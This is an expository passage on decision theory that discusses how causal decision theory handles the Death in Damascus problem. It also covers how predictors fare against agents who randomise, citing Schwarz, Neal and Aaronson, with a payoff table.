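CDT does worse only if Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin, as Ahmed assumes. But Schwarz argues that in that case CDT has no stable recommendation. It doesn't recommend indecision, because an undecided agent is certain to die and going to either city looks better than that. It doesn't recommend the toss either, because an agent who is sure of tossing the coin would do slightly better to save the fee and go straight to one of the cities.

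Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd, and suggests imagining that the fee is the loss of both arms. Someone about to choose the toss thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so they could keep their arms and have the same chance of survival by going straight to either one. The toss then no longer seems so clearly right, though settling on a city without it still means almost certain death. Schwarz accepts that the toss is the best of the unstable choices to have settled on. A backup rule based on that ranking would make CDT recommend the toss after all.

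### Predicting people who randomise

Neal finds Nozick's rule against randomising in Newcomb's problem unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the opaque box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes instead that a predictor who foresees that you will take one box with probability *p* should fill the opaque box with probability *p*. EDT then recommends a *p* of 1 and CDT a *p* of 0, so the two theories still disagree. But the predictor would be right only half the time about someone who uses a fair coin.

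Neal's example of people who choose with random devices also applies to Death in Damascus. Suppose half the population carries a device that outputs "stay" with probability 0.8, and the other half carries one that does so with probability 0.2. Death can tell the devices apart and goes to the city that each person's device favours. If people follow their devices, Death is right 80% of the time.

Everyone can work out exactly where Death will be, but until their device gives its answer, they should be 80% confident that the prediction is right. Neal considers requiring only this overall confidence when people in Newcomb's problem may randomise.

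| Chance that the device says "stay" | Death's location | Average payoff from following the device | Payoff from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Damascus | 1.8 | 9, by fleeing |
| 0.2 | Aleppo | 1.2 | 10, by staying |

The 80% accuracy lasts only while people leave the choice to their devices. If they all act on what they know instead, everyone survives and Death's accuracy falls to zero. In Newcomb's problem, people with such devices have much less reason to ignore them. Someone whose device favours one box knows that the million is there, and gains an average of only $800 by taking both boxes instead of leaving the choice to the device. If everyone took both boxes, the predictor would still be right about the half whose devices favoured doing so.

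People who are going to randomise can also choose their odds. If Death knows the exact odds but not the result, it can do no better than go to the more likely city. That catches 80% of people who use either device, and 56.25% of those who stay with the probability given by the causal equilibrium. It catches half of those who use a fair coin, even if they announce the method in advance.
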